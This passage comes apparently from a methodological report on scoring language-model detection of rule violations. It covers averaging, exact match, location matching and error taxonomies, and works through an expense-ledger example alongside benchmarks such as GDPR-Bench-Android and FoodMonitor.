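The recall of 40% is a micro average, which pools all five violations. A macro average instead computes recall for each rule and gives every rule equal weight. The model found one of the two violations of R1 (wrong totals), the only violation of R2 (missing receipts), and no violations of R3 (self-approval) or R4 (dates outside the period). Its macro recall is (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

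The two averages are close here because no rule has far more violations than the others. Suppose instead that a set of ledgers has 91 wrong totals and three violations of each other rule. A model that finds every wrong total and nothing else has a micro recall of 91% and a macro recall of 25%. Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, warn that a system checking apps against privacy law may learn to spot common problems with consent and miss breaches of rarer but critical duties, such as those on how long a company may keep data.

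A program that ignores the input and always reports the most common labels can match or beat some published results. Metz, Spolaôr and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures*, built one that reports as many labels as an average item has, and compared it with published results on ten widely used datasets. It equalled or beat 12.8% of those results, and 43.0% on one dataset. Most of the papers concerned did not explain their poor results. The studies predate modern language models, but the comparison takes very little work, and anyone who publishes a new test could include it.

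Macro averages have the opposite weakness, because a few lucky findings on rare rules can raise them a lot. Suppose the model added R3 and R4 to its report for all ten records. It would gain two true positives and 18 false positives. Its pooled F1 would fall from 0.50 to 0.29, but its macro F1 would rise from 0.375 to 0.47. Lipton and colleagues saw this happen with a system that labelled biomedical articles using 26,853 possible terms. When tuned to maximise macro F1, it attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

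Two formulas are also called "macro F1". One averages the F1 of each rule, and the other takes the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, reports that they can differ by as much as 0.5. On the ledger, the first formula gives 0.375. The model never reported R3 or R4, so it has no precision for them, and the second formula gives 0.375 if the missing values count as zero or 0.50 if they are left out. Opitz read 42 overview papers from language processing competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their score. One team learned too late that the organisers were using the other macro F1.

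If neither the key nor the report lists a violation for a record, the Jaccard formula divides zero by zero. Counting such records as perfect gives the ledger report an average overlap of 0.65 across records, while leaving them out gives 0.30. Most records in a realistic input are clean, so readers can't interpret the average unless a paper states which convention it uses.

### When violations become rarer

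Suppose the same model is used at a company whose staff make fewer mistakes, so that violations occur in 2% of record-rule pairs instead of 12.5%. The model still finds 40% of violations and still reports a false one for one in 35 clean pairs. Among 1,000 pairs, it now finds eight of 20 violations and adds 28 false findings. Only because violations are rarer, its precision falls from 67% to 22% and its F1 from 0.50 to 0.29, while its accuracy rises from 90% to 96%.

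Recall stays the same in this example because it depends only on what happens when a violation is present. As Opitz explains, this makes recall more useful than precision for predicting results elsewhere. A model's precision is its recall times the rate of violations, divided by the rate at which the model reports them, which here gives 0.40 × 0.02 / 0.036 = 22%. An old precision figure isn't enough to work out recall in a new setting. Predicting from recall assumes that the new violations are as hard to find as the old ones.

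Seeding a short document with five violations lets a researcher measure completeness efficiently, but it also makes precision look better than it would be in ordinary use.

One remedy is to average the recall on violating pairs (40%) with the share of clean pairs the model doesn't flag (97%). The result, 69%, doesn't depend on how common violations are, and both the blank report and the list of all 40 pairs get 50%. But the average can still make a model look better than it is. At the second company, a model that flags only 3% of clean pairs produces more than three false findings for every real one.

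### Counts and severity

Count error is the number of violations reported minus the number present. The ledger report has a count error of −2. A model could bring this to zero by adding two more false findings, so count error does not measure whether the findings are correct. It helps diagnose why recall is low by distinguishing a model that consistently reports too few violations from one that reports the right number in the wrong places.

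Errors in opposite directions also cancel in an average. GPT-4.1's mean count error on SATA-BENCH was only −0.04, but when Xu and colleagues ignored the sign of each error, the mean was 0.85 options per question. GPT-4.1 selected the right number of options on only 45.5% of questions, and even the best of the 27 models did so on only 48.0%.

None of the scores so far gives the self-approved claim in record 5 more weight than a wrong total. An auditor could give the self-approval a weight of 5 and each other violation a weight of 1, then divide the weight of the violations found by the total weight. The model found two violations with a weight of 1 each, so it would score 2 out of 9, or 22%. If it had reported the self-approval instead of the missing receipt, it would have scored 67%, and its plain recall would still have been 40%.

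The weights depend on judgement, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can favour almost any model. A program could also exploit the weights by accusing every claimant of self-approval, which would give it a weighted recall of 56% but a precision of 10%. Weighted recall is therefore most useful when reported alongside unweighted recall, with the weights fixed before the test.

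### From finding something to finding everything

Suppose an input has *k* violations and a model finds each with probability *r*, independently of the others. It misses all of them with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*, so it finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. It finds all of them with probability *r*^*k*. With *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, the model has a 96.9% chance of finding at least one violation and a 3.1% chance of finding all five.

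| Chance of finding each violation | Violations present | Finds at least one | Finds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 5 | over 99.9% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 5 | over 99.9% | 59.0% |
| 90% | 10 | over 99.9% | 34.9% |

To find all five violations in 90% of inputs, a model would need to find each one with a probability of about 98%. With ten violations, that probability would need to be about 99%.

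Exact match is harder still, because the model must also report nothing false. Even with perfect recall, a model that makes a false finding on an average of one in 35 clean pairs, as in the ledger, would have an exact match on only about 36% of ledgers with 35 clean pairs, because it would make at least one false finding on the rest. A longer ledger would lower the figure again.

These figures assume independence, which is doubtful, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a model finds each violation 80% of the time in half of the ledgers and 20% of the time in the other half. Its average is still 50%, but with five violations per ledger it now finds at least one in 83.6% of ledgers and all five in 16.4%. In the extreme case, where it finds either all the violations in a ledger or none, both figures are 50%. Clustered misses therefore make a model less likely to find at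 least one violation and more likely to find all of them.

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to industrial documents. If each of ten items has a 90% chance of being right, the whole document has about a 35% chance of being right. They add that the true figure can be lower when one wrong assumption causes a cascade of errors. That is possible if the 90% comes from items tested separately, because the cascade then lowers the accuracy of each item too. But if 90% is the average accuracy within whole documents, errors that cluster in some documents leave more documents with no errors, so the true figure would be higher than 35%.

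Results from Vietnam's school-leaving exam show this clustering. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions with four true/false statements each. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all four right in about 73.5% of questions, but it did so in 81.0%. Judging a given statement is easier than searching a document for an unknown number of violations, so the difference may not be the same size in that task.

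Finding one violation can also make a model less likely to find the others. A model that always finds exactly one of five violations and then stops has an average recall of 20%. If it found each violation independently 20% of the time, it would find at least one in 67% of ledgers and all five in 0.03%. Because it stops after one, the actual figures are 100% and zero. Average recall doesn't show which of these patterns a model follows, so researchers have to count complete reports directly.

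### The dispute over exact match

Exact match gives a report zero whether it misses one of nine violations or all nine. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* makes this criticism of the score in general. On a difficult test, every model may score close to zero, and researchers then can't tell whether a new method has doubled recall or had no effect.

Exact match also depends heavily on the test. More violations, records or rules create more chances to fail, so a rate of 30% on one test may reflect better checking than 60% on another. Mistakes in the answer key can also lower the rate. If each of nine entries in a key independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the whole key has only a 63% chance of being right, and a perfect model would appear to fail on more than a third of inputs.

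Another objection to exact match is that it can favour reporting no violations even when a record probably has one. Suppose a model gives a record a 40% chance of breaking no rule, a 30% chance of breaking only R2, and a 30% chance of breaking both R2 and R3. Its best strategy under exact match is to report nothing, since that is the answer most likely to be exactly right. Under Hamming loss, its best strategy is to report R2, which has a 60% chance of being broken.

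*A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) explains that a system needs to know which labels tend to occur together to do well on exact match, but in theory doesn't need to for Hamming loss. The conflict between the two scores may be mild in practice, at least with few rules. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, note that when there are few possible labels, algorithms trained to minimise Hamming loss often do at least as well on exact match as those trained for it directly, and they give a theoretical explanation.

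One argument for exact match is that some users need the full list, such as staff who repair only what the model reports. Average recall also doesn't show whether missed violations are concentrated in a few inputs or spread across all of them. Suppose two models each have a recall of 50% over ten ledgers that contain the same number of violations. One finds every violation in five ledgers and none in the other five, while the other finds half the violations in every ledger. After staff repair the reported violations, five ledgers are correct with the first model and none with the second. Exact match gives the first model 50% and the second 0%, provided that neither reports false violations.

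A compromise is to give partial credit that grows faster as a report nears completion. Vietnam's education ministry has marked its true/false questions this way since 2025. Each question has four statements, and one correct answer earns 0.10 points, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.50 and all four earn 1.00. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B and a fixed string of answers, chosen without reading the questions, each got 11 of 16 statements right. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right across the four questions, for 1.75 points, while the fixed string got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right, for 2.35.

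That result also shows that the ministry's scheme can reward luck. The fixed string was chosen without any knowledge of biology, and it beat the model because its correct guesses happened to fall in the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that random guessing earns an average of 0.31 points per question under the scheme, compared with 0.25 on an ordinary question with four options. Guessing earns much less when a model must find violations among many records, so a similar scheme might work better there. Squaring recall would have roughly the same effect as the ministry's scale and would give the ledger report 0.16.

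The objections are good reasons not to rank models by exact match alone, especially while most scores are low, but they don't justify treating high recall as a substitute for complete reports. For a user who relies on the list, the share of complete reports matters most, and recall helps explain it.

### Which figures to publish

A single combined score would make comparison easier, but readers couldn't tell from it what had gone wrong. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) describe a task in which models draw diagrams from written descriptions. Changing the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's logic score from 67.7 to 80.6 but lowered its combined score. They also found that a program that always outputs "AAA" scores 17.55 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 19.72 for the early language model GPT-2.

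Four figures cover most of what a reader needs to know about completeness:

- **Recall for each rule**, with the number of violations behind it. This exposes a model that finds only common violations, and a blank report scores zero.
- **Precision**, with the share of pairs that contain a violation. This exposes a model that reports everything, and lets readers judge how precision might change elsewhere.
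- **The false-alarm rate on clean inputs**, which exposes a model that always answers "yes".
- **The exact-match rate on faulty inputs**, separately for inputs with one violation, two violations and so on. Leaving out clean inputs prevents a blank report from earning credit.

For the ledger, recall is 1 of 2 for wrong totals, 1 of 1 for missing receipts, 0 of 1 for self-approval and 0 of 1 for dates. Precision is 2 of 3, with violations in 12.5% of pairs. Exact match is 0 of 1, and a false-alarm rate cannot be computed from one faulty ledger. If researchers also publish the answer key and the models' full reports, readers can apply their own severity weights and compute any other score in the table.

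## How the location of a violation is scored

Each finding in the ledger report names one record and one rule, so a program can look it up in the answer key. In many other tests, a model may mark a whole paragraph when only one date in it is wrong, or point to the line above the faulty one. Researchers then have to decide which findings match which violations, and two reasonable ways of matching them can give the same report very different scores.

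### Pairing reports with violations

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the unit of location, such as a file, a line of code, a row, a cell or a span of text (a run of consecutive characters).
2. Choose a tolerance, meaning how far a report may be from the true place and still count.
3. Pair reports with violations, using each report and each violation at most once. If the test also asks which rule was broken, both must name the same rule.
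4. Count the pairs as true positives, the leftover reports as false positives and the leftover violations as misses.

With the record as the unit and no tolerance, two of the three findings in the ledger report match real violations. With a tolerance of one row, the wrong total that the model reported in record 8 also matches the real one in record 7, which leaves no false positives. Recall for the same report rises from 2/5 to 3/5 and F1 from 0.50 to 0.75.

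This tolerance is a bad idea for a ledger. If the error is in record 7 but the model reports record 8, an employee who checks record 8 finds a correct sum and has no reason to look at record 7. Tolerance makes more sense when a violation has no exact location. For example, if an app opens the camera without asking for consent, a reviewer could reasonably point to the line that opens the camera or to the line above it, where the check should be. A good test of any tolerance is whether someone who looked at the reported location would see the problem.

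A larger unit can have the same effect as a tolerance. Suppose the ledger is printed on two pages of five records each, and the page is the unit. The model reported a wrong total on page 2, which does contain one, in record 7. Recall is again 3/5 and F1 is 0.75.

When scoring allows a tolerance, the score can depend on the order in which the program pairs reports with errors. Suppose the totals in rows 7 and 9 are wrong and a model reports rows 8 and 10. With a tolerance of one row, the report on row 8 could match either error. Both reports match if the program pairs row 8 with row 7, but if it pairs row 8 with row 9, the report on row 10 has nothing to match. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models that look for translation errors, avoids this problem by choosing the pairing with the most matches.

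Duplicates also need a stated rule. If the model reports the wrong total in record 2 twice, in different words, a program that counts correct findings would count three and put recall at 60%, although the model found only two violations. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) prevents this with one-to-one matching and counts the extra report as a false positive, which would lower the ledger report's precision from 67% to 50%. *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* instead merges several hits on one tumour into a single true positive, which would leave precision at 67%. Merging seems fairer for an occasional repeat, since a reader can dismiss it in seconds, but it would let a model repeat every finding ten times without penalty.

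### Reports that partly overlap an error

Suppose a wrong date takes up 20 characters of a document. One model marks the whole 200-character paragraph around it, and another marks only five characters of the date. Researchers have scored such cases in several ways.

The strictest approach requires the model's mark to have the same boundaries as the error. The main method in *Beyond Prompts* gives full credit for an overlap of even one character. An alternative in the same study gives partial credit using precision, the share of the model's mark that overlaps the error, and recall, the share of the error that the mark covers. *JuICE* (2026), a test on cultural errors in text, uses intersection over union, which divides the length of the overlap by the total length the two spans cover together. *Mycelium* (2026), on detecting hallucinations, proposes a score that counts a mark as correct only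 if it lies entirely inside the true error.

| Matching rule | Marks the whole paragraph | Marks five characters of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Identical boundaries | no match | no match |
| Any overlap | match | match |
| Credit by share of overlap | precision 0.10, recall 1.00 | precision 1.00, recall 0.25 |
| Intersection over union above 0.2 | no match (0.10) | match (0.25) |
| Mark lies inside the error | no match | match |

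Full credit for any overlap is the easiest rule to exploit, because a model that marks the entire document overlaps every error in it. One-to-one matching limits this exploit, since each mark can match only one error. The inside-the-error rule gives full credit to marks that are too small, such as one character of a long faulty passage.

The cut-off for a match is often set by convention. *FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks*, a radiology abstract, points out that an arbitrary distance limit makes the resulting score arbitrary too. *JuICE* instead uses a cut-off of 0.2, which the researchers chose to agree with a language model's judgements of whether pairs of marks and explanations referred to the same underlying problem. This bases the cut-off on what the marks and explanations mean, but the result depends on the judgement of the model, Gemma 4 31B.

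The choice of scorer can affect which methods look useful. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system that finds errors in translations of Arabic dialects. Widening the system's marks raised its score by 0.0090 under the scorer in use, but by only 0.0019 under a scorer that gives credit in proportion to overlap. Both gains are small, and wider marks do not mean that the system found more errors.

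Scoring the same report twice can help explain a low result. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) first requires both the location and the type of a violation to be correct, then only the location. The difference between the two scores is how much the score drops because of wrong types. Both versions require exact boundaries, so a mark that is one character too long counts the same as an error that the model missed completely.

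### Where a violation shows and where the fault lies

Record 2 of the ledger has a net amount of 60, tax of 12 and a total of 82, so it breaks R1, the rule that the net amount and tax must add up to the total. R1 alone is not enough to tell which number is wrong. The total may be 10 too high, but the clerk could also have typed 60 instead of 70, or 12 instead of 22. The total is the likely mistake, because tax is 20% of the net amount in all ten records, including this one.

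Massoli's work on survey data distinguishes the place where a rule fails from the value at fault. Suppose a "yes" to one question requires an answer to the next, and the next is blank. The rule fails at the blank, but the wrong value may be the "yes". Massoli therefore lists, for each failed rule, every field that could be changed to fix the failure. In an extract of 15,000 household records, 757 broke a rule that six percentages must add up to 100, and any of the six fields could be at fault in each case.

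Sometimes the fault lies outside the record. Massoli's program made 10,146 of 10,158 inconsistent records consistent. The other 12 lacked a required value that should have come from an external file, which had no entry for those households. A checker that reports the missing value is right about where the violation appears, but someone has to obtain the missing data to fix it.

Statistics offices often follow a principle that Fellegi and Holt published in 1976, which is to change as few fields as possible to make the record satisfy every rule. If some fields are more reliable than others, the offices weight the fields and change the set with the lowest total weight. This works well when one wrong value breaks several rules. In record 6, for example, the altered total broke the rules about sums and receipts. Correcting it repairs both, so the principle selects the right field.

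The principle of making the fewest changes can also select the wrong field. Suppose claims over 100 need a receipt, and a claim without one lists a net amount of 90, tax of 18 and a total of 98. Correcting the total to 108 would also mean adding a receipt, which makes two changes, while lowering the tax to 8 takes only one. With equal weights, the principle rules out the total as the error, even though the tax is exactly 20% of the net amount, which suggests that the total is wrong. Massoli likewise cautions that a record can be consistent without containing the true values.

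When a program seeds an error by changing a cell in a sum, its log records which cell it changed, but the input may not show which one it was. If the answer key accepts only that cell, a model that guesses another cell in the same sum gets both a miss and a false positive. A fairer key would accept any cell that the rule involves, or score the broken rule and the suspected cell separately.

A perfect score for finding failed rules may reveal little about whether a method can locate the error, as Massoli's check on artificial records shows. A program tried to alter 2,500 valid records and kept only the 2,265 alterations that the rule-checker could detect. The checker therefore flagged all 2,265. It reported 2,683 conflicts because one alteration can break several rules. Massoli notes that the experiment did not test whether the method could identify the altered cell.

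### Files, modules and lines of code

In *GDPR-Bench-Android*, Ran, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested how results change with the unit used to score location. They collected 1,951 violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, from 15 open-source Android projects. Three graduate researchers labelled the code, and an expert in technology and law checked the labels. More than half of the violations come from one remote-control tool, AhMyth.

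The researchers compared eight language models with three other systems. Formal-AST applies fixed rules to the structure of the code. ReAct is an agent built on GPT-4o that can search the code and look up articles of the law. The third gives a model the text of the law and similar labelled examples before it answers. Its results are hard to interpret because the examples come from the test's answer key.

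Each system ranked the articles of the GDPR that a file, a module (such as a class) or a line might violate. The main score was Accuracy@k, the share of cases in which at least one correct article is among the system's first *k* guesses. These are some of the results for *k* = 1:

| System | File | Module | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 17.4% | 17.1% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 9.4% | 27.4% |
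| Formal-AST | 9.8% | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 4.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.7% | 3.0% | 61.6% |

The ranking nearly reverses from files to lines. Qwen2.5-72B rises from tenth of the eleven systems to first, while DeepSeek-R1 falls from second to tenth. Ran and colleagues explain this by the amount of context. A single line often contains a recognisable problem, such as a call that opens the camera, and a model can name the relevant article from general knowledge. In a long file, it first has to find the call, and the agent's search tool helps with that. Formal-AST has the opposite problem because many of its rules look for something missing, such as a consent check, and a single line can't show whether the check exists elsewhere.

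By the definitions used here, this task measures identification, although Ran and colleagues call it localisation. The models received code and had to name the articles it violated, but never had to state where the violation was. The unit of code therefore changed how much they had to read, not how precisely they had to locate a violation.

Accuracy@k is also a poor measure of completeness. One line in the test opens the camera and violates both Article 6 (lawful basis) and Article 32 (security). A model that puts Article 6 first gets full marks even if it never mentions Article 32. The metric also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The ledger has only four rules, so a program that listed all four for every faulty record would score 100% for *k* = 4 without reading the records.

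A similar effect may inflate the published scores. Four articles account for 74% of the labelled violations, so a fixed list of those four would include the right article about 74% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's Accuracy@4 on lines was 79.7%. On files, the best score for *k* = 4 was 39.4%, which the fixed list would probably beat, since a file usually has several violations and one match is enough. Ran and colleagues do not report this baseline.

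In a second task, models had to list every article that each of 887 code snippets violates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, at 13.1%, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 2.3%. These figures are probably exact-match rates, because the paper describes the task that way elsewhere and because its formula for accuracy, which counts each article separately, would give a blank report about 90%. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between naming one article and naming all of them is more informative than the scores.

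Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing location in their study of Android apps under Brazilian, Singaporean and Canadian law. They ask models to rank the files, modules and lines where a violation may be. They combine the three results in a harmonic mean with a penalty for variation, so a model that finds the right file but not the right line scores poorly. The combined score helps readers choose a dependable tool, but they still need the three separate figures to see whether a model fails on files, modules or lines.

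### Wrong place or wrong violation

A false finding may point to the wrong place, name the wrong violation, or both. *FoodMonitor* (Xu, Shui and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors in surveillance video from commercial kitchens. Its 477 one-minute clips contain 3,307 violations, such as missing masks and uncovered bins. Violations by people are scored per person. A model receives one frame per second and a list of 27 things to check, and must draw a box around the offender at ten or more moments.

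A program first checks the location of each finding. It compares the model's boxes with the recorded positions of each person and requires an average intersection over union of at least 0.3. At least 60% of the boxes must also fall within half a second of a recorded position. If the finding passes, a language model checks whether its category and description match a violation in the answer key. Each violation can be matched only once. Precision is the share of findings that pass both checks.

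| Model | Findings on a real person | Of those, violation matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 72.9% | 45.9% | 33.5% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 57.3% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.6% | 60.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% |
| GLM-4.6V | 38.5% | 61.4% | 23.6% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 10.9% | 66.5% | 7.2% | 4.5% |

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Flash have almost the same precision and recall but different weaknesses. Most of Doubao's false findings (59%) were on a real person but named a violation that did not match the key, while most of Gemini 3 Flash's (63%) gave the wrong location. A developer might give Doubao clearer rules and Gemini 3 Flash a separate program that tracks people. Location was the main problem for nine of the eleven models.

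The percentages in the second column are not directly comparable across models, because the program runs the second check only on findings that passed the first. Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest percentage, but that percentage is based only on the 11% of its findings that were on a real person, and those may be the easiest cases. The program never checks the violation type in the other 89%, so some of those findings may have the wrong type as well as the wrong location.

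The second check is also too lenient because it compares a finding with the violations of everyone in the clip, not only those of the person in the box. If a model wrongly reports that a cook is not wearing a mask, the finding can count as correct when a colleague in the same clip is not wearing one. This may happen often, since more than three quarters of the clips show several people and 72% of all violations concern hygiene or dress, mostly masks. The flaw is serious because the system is meant to hold individuals accountable.

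The two checks explain false findings but not misses. Some misses may be violations that a model detected but located wrongly. However, Doubao made only about 64 findings for every 100 violations by people, calculated by dividing recall by precision. Each finding can match at most one violation, so at least about 36 of every 100 would remain unmatched even if every finding were correct and every box accurate.

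### Recall at different numbers of false findings

Most of these scores judge a finished list of findings, and the length of that list depends partly on how cautious the model is. Radiologists account for caution with free-response studies, in which a reader marks every suspicious place in an image and gives each mark a confidence score (Sun, Liu and Zhou, 2025, *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*). Researchers then calculate the results at each possible confidence cut-off. The free-response (FROC) curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per image.

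Suppose the model that checked the ledger had considered six findings and reported only those with a confidence above 60%:

| Confidence | Finding | Real? | Violations found so far | False findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | R1 in record 2 | yes | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| 90% | R2 in record 5 | yes | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| 70% | R1 in record 8 | no | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| 50% | R1 in record 7 | yes | 3 of 5 | 1 |
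| 40% | R2 in record 9 | no | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| 30% | R4 in record 9 | yes | 4 of 5 | 2 |

The last two columns give the points of the curve. The original report misses both the wrong total in record 7 and the self-approved claim in record 5. With a cut-off just below 50%, the model would have reported the wrong total without adding any false findings. The self-approved claim is not on the list at any confidence, so no cut-off would recover it and the curve stops at 80%.

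The main benefit for language models would be fairer comparisons. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, a curve would show how many planted errors GPT-5.5 and a more selective tool each catch when limited to, say, five false comments per paper. Someone would first have to judge which comments are false. *Unsupervised Detection of Post-Stroke Brain Abnormalities* (2025) reports recall this way, at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 false marks per image. Such limits are easier to relate to a reader's workload than precision is, and they depend less on how common violations are.

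An alternative version of the curve replaces the horizontal axis with the false-alarm rate at every cut-off, which is the share of clean images that have at least one false mark. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* notes that patients with more lesions count for more in an ordinary FROC curve, and uses a weighted version in which every patient counts equally. The same weighting would stop a few ledgers with many violations from dominating a test.

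The curve requires a confidence score for each finding, and most of the tests described so far do not collect one. Real findings should generally score higher than false ones, but the scores need not be accurate probabilities. Agreement between models is one possible source of these scores. In *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026*, it ranked a real error above a false one in 70% to 74% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers judged agreement too weak to filter findings on its own.

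Sun and colleagues' method for putting margins of error on these curves assumes that marks on the same image are independent, which they consider plausible for imaging software. This is less plausible for a language model, which writes its findings one after another and may repeat the same misreading in several of them. Researchers could avoid the assumption by resampling whole documents to estimate the uncertainty.

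## Error taxonomies that show what accuracy conceals

FoodMonitor sorted false findings into classes, which distinguished two models with almost the same precision and recall. A set of such classes is a taxonomy. Researchers can sort errors by outcome (how the report differs from the answer key), by the kind of rule the model overlooked, or by cause (what went wrong in the model's reasoning). A program can sort by outcome or by rule, because it only has to compare two lists. Sorting by cause takes judgement, and people and models often judge differently.

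### Sorting reports by outcome

On a clean input, a blank report is correct and any other report is a false alarm. On a faulty input, these questions assign each report to one class, with duplicate findings counted once:

1. Does the report match the answer key exactly? It is complete.
2. Does it list every violation, plus at least one that doesn't exist? It is over-reporting.
3. Does it list some of the violations and nothing false? It is partial detection.
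4. Does it name none of the rules that the input breaks? It has missed everything.
5. Does it name each rule as often as the key does, but with at least one violation in the wrong record? It has the right rules in the wrong place.
6. If none of these applies, the report is a mixture.

No report can get a "yes" to more than one of the first five questions, so their order doesn't affect the result.

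The model's report on the expense ledger is a mixture. It is neither complete nor over-reporting because it misses violations, and it isn't partial detection because it includes a false finding in record 8. It names two rules that the ledger breaks, so it hasn't missed everything. It lists R1 (wrong totals) twice, as the key does, but never lists R3 (self-approval) or R4 (dates outside the period), so the answer to the fifth question is also no.

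| Report on the ledger | Precision | Recall | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five violations | 100% | 100% | complete |
| All five, plus R1 in record 8 | 83% | 100% | over-reporting |
| All five, but with R1 in record 8 instead of record 7 | 80% | 80% | right rules, wrong place |
| R1 in record 2 and R2 in record 5 | 100% | 40% | partial detection |
| The model's report | 67% | 40% | mixture |
| Blank | undefined | 0% | everything missed |

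The classes leave the company with different work, since striking out a false finding is easier than searching the ledger again for missing ones.

In a long input with many violations, almost every imperfect report will be a mixture, so researchers should also publish what each mixture contains. The ledger report has two correct findings, one wrong total attributed to record 8 instead of record 7, and two omitted violations. Pairing records 7 and 8 as a single error is only a scoring convention, because the model may have overlooked the wrong total in record 7 and separately misadded record 8.

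### Sorting by kind of rule

Malarkkan and colleagues divide the rules in FinRule-Bench into arithmetic rules, structural and classification rules, conditional rules, and rules that reconcile several sections of a financial statement. In the ledger, R1 is arithmetic, and R2 is conditional because it requires a receipt only for claims over 100. None of the ledger's rules spans several records, but a company could add one that does, such as a ban on using the same receipt for two claims. To check that rule, a model has to compare records that may be far apart in the ledger.

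Suppose two models check a larger set of ledgers with 40 violations:

| Kind of rule | Example | Violations | Model A finds | Model B finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The total equals net plus tax | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Structural | Every claim has a valid expense code | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Conditional | Claims over 100 have a receipt | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Spanning several records | No receipt supports two claims | 10 | 0 | 7 |
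| All | | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Both models have a recall of 75%. Averaging recall over the four kinds gives the same figure, because each kind has the same number of violations. Model A misses every reused receipt, but its failure is easier to fix. A short program can find repeated receipt numbers, and the company would then catch all 40 violations. Model B's misses are scattered, so no single addition would catch them all. Ten violations of each kind is a small sample, though, and a model that misses all ten could still have a true recall of up to about 31% for that kind.

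Medical advice shows a similar split. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, collected 2,756 cases from online forums where verified doctors had answered questions. A small language model turned the doctors' advice into yes/no criteria, about six per case, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers of 38 models met them. Some criteria ask for something the answer should include, such as the likely cause of an illness. Others describe a mistake it should avoid, such as recommending antibiotics for a virus. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories, three of which appear here with the error rates of six models from January 2026 or earlier:

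| Model | Accuracy | Safety | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 38.2% | 49.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 42.0% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 44.0% | 48.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 45.5% | 45.0% | 55.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 45.8% | 47.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.3% | 52.9% | 68.5% |

Five of the six models had their lowest error rates on accuracy, while GPT-OSS had a very slightly lower rate on safety. All six had error rates 10 to 20 percentage points higher on completeness. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. An answer can pass a criterion about avoiding a mistake by leaving the subject out, and such criteria probably concern accuracy and safety more often than completeness. The completeness criteria also depend on what the doctors in one discussion happened to mention. But two physicians who reviewed a sample of 292 criteria accepted 96% and 91% of them, so most were at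 least reasonable.

### Sorting by cause

The model missed the self-approved claim in record 5, where Diaz is both claimant and approver. At least four causes could have produced that omission, and each suggests a follow-up test:

| Cause | What may have happened | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | The model applied R3 only to claims that had a receipt | Ask which records R3 covers |
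| Ignored evidence | It never used the approver column | Ask it to copy out the claimant and approver for record 5 |
| Faulty inference | It used both names but drew the wrong conclusion | Give it only the two names and R3 |
| Stopping early | It found the missing receipt and moved on | Add the receipt and run the check again |

The report is consistent with all four causes, so a researcher needs tests like these or an account of the model's intermediate steps to tell which one applies.

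Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, collected explanations from models looking for security flaws in C and C++ code. One common flaw is use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it again. In their example, a model correctly reports a use-after-free, but an out-of-date comment misleads it into blaming a function that doesn't release any memory. The real fault is a few lines further down, so a developer who trusted the explanation would repair the wrong line.

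The researchers made each model fill in a form. It had to list the relevant variables and operations, trace the state of the memory step by step, judge each type of flaw and give a verdict. They defined eight classes of error in these forms and compared how often their checks flagged six of them beside right and wrong verdicts:

| Class | What is wrong in the form | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
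|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | A relevant variable or operation is missing or invented, or has the wrong starting state | 51% | 48% |
| External assumption | A guess about code outside the excerpt appears as fact | – | – |
| State transition error | The memory has the wrong state after an operation, or the order is wrong | 39% | 39% |
| Alias error | The trace confuses or loses two names for the same memory | – | – |
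| Incomplete trace | A relevant step is missing | 31% | 31% |
| Fabricated path | The trace follows a route that doesn't exist | 23% | 22% |
| Reliance on dead code | The argument rests on code that never runs | 0% | 0% |
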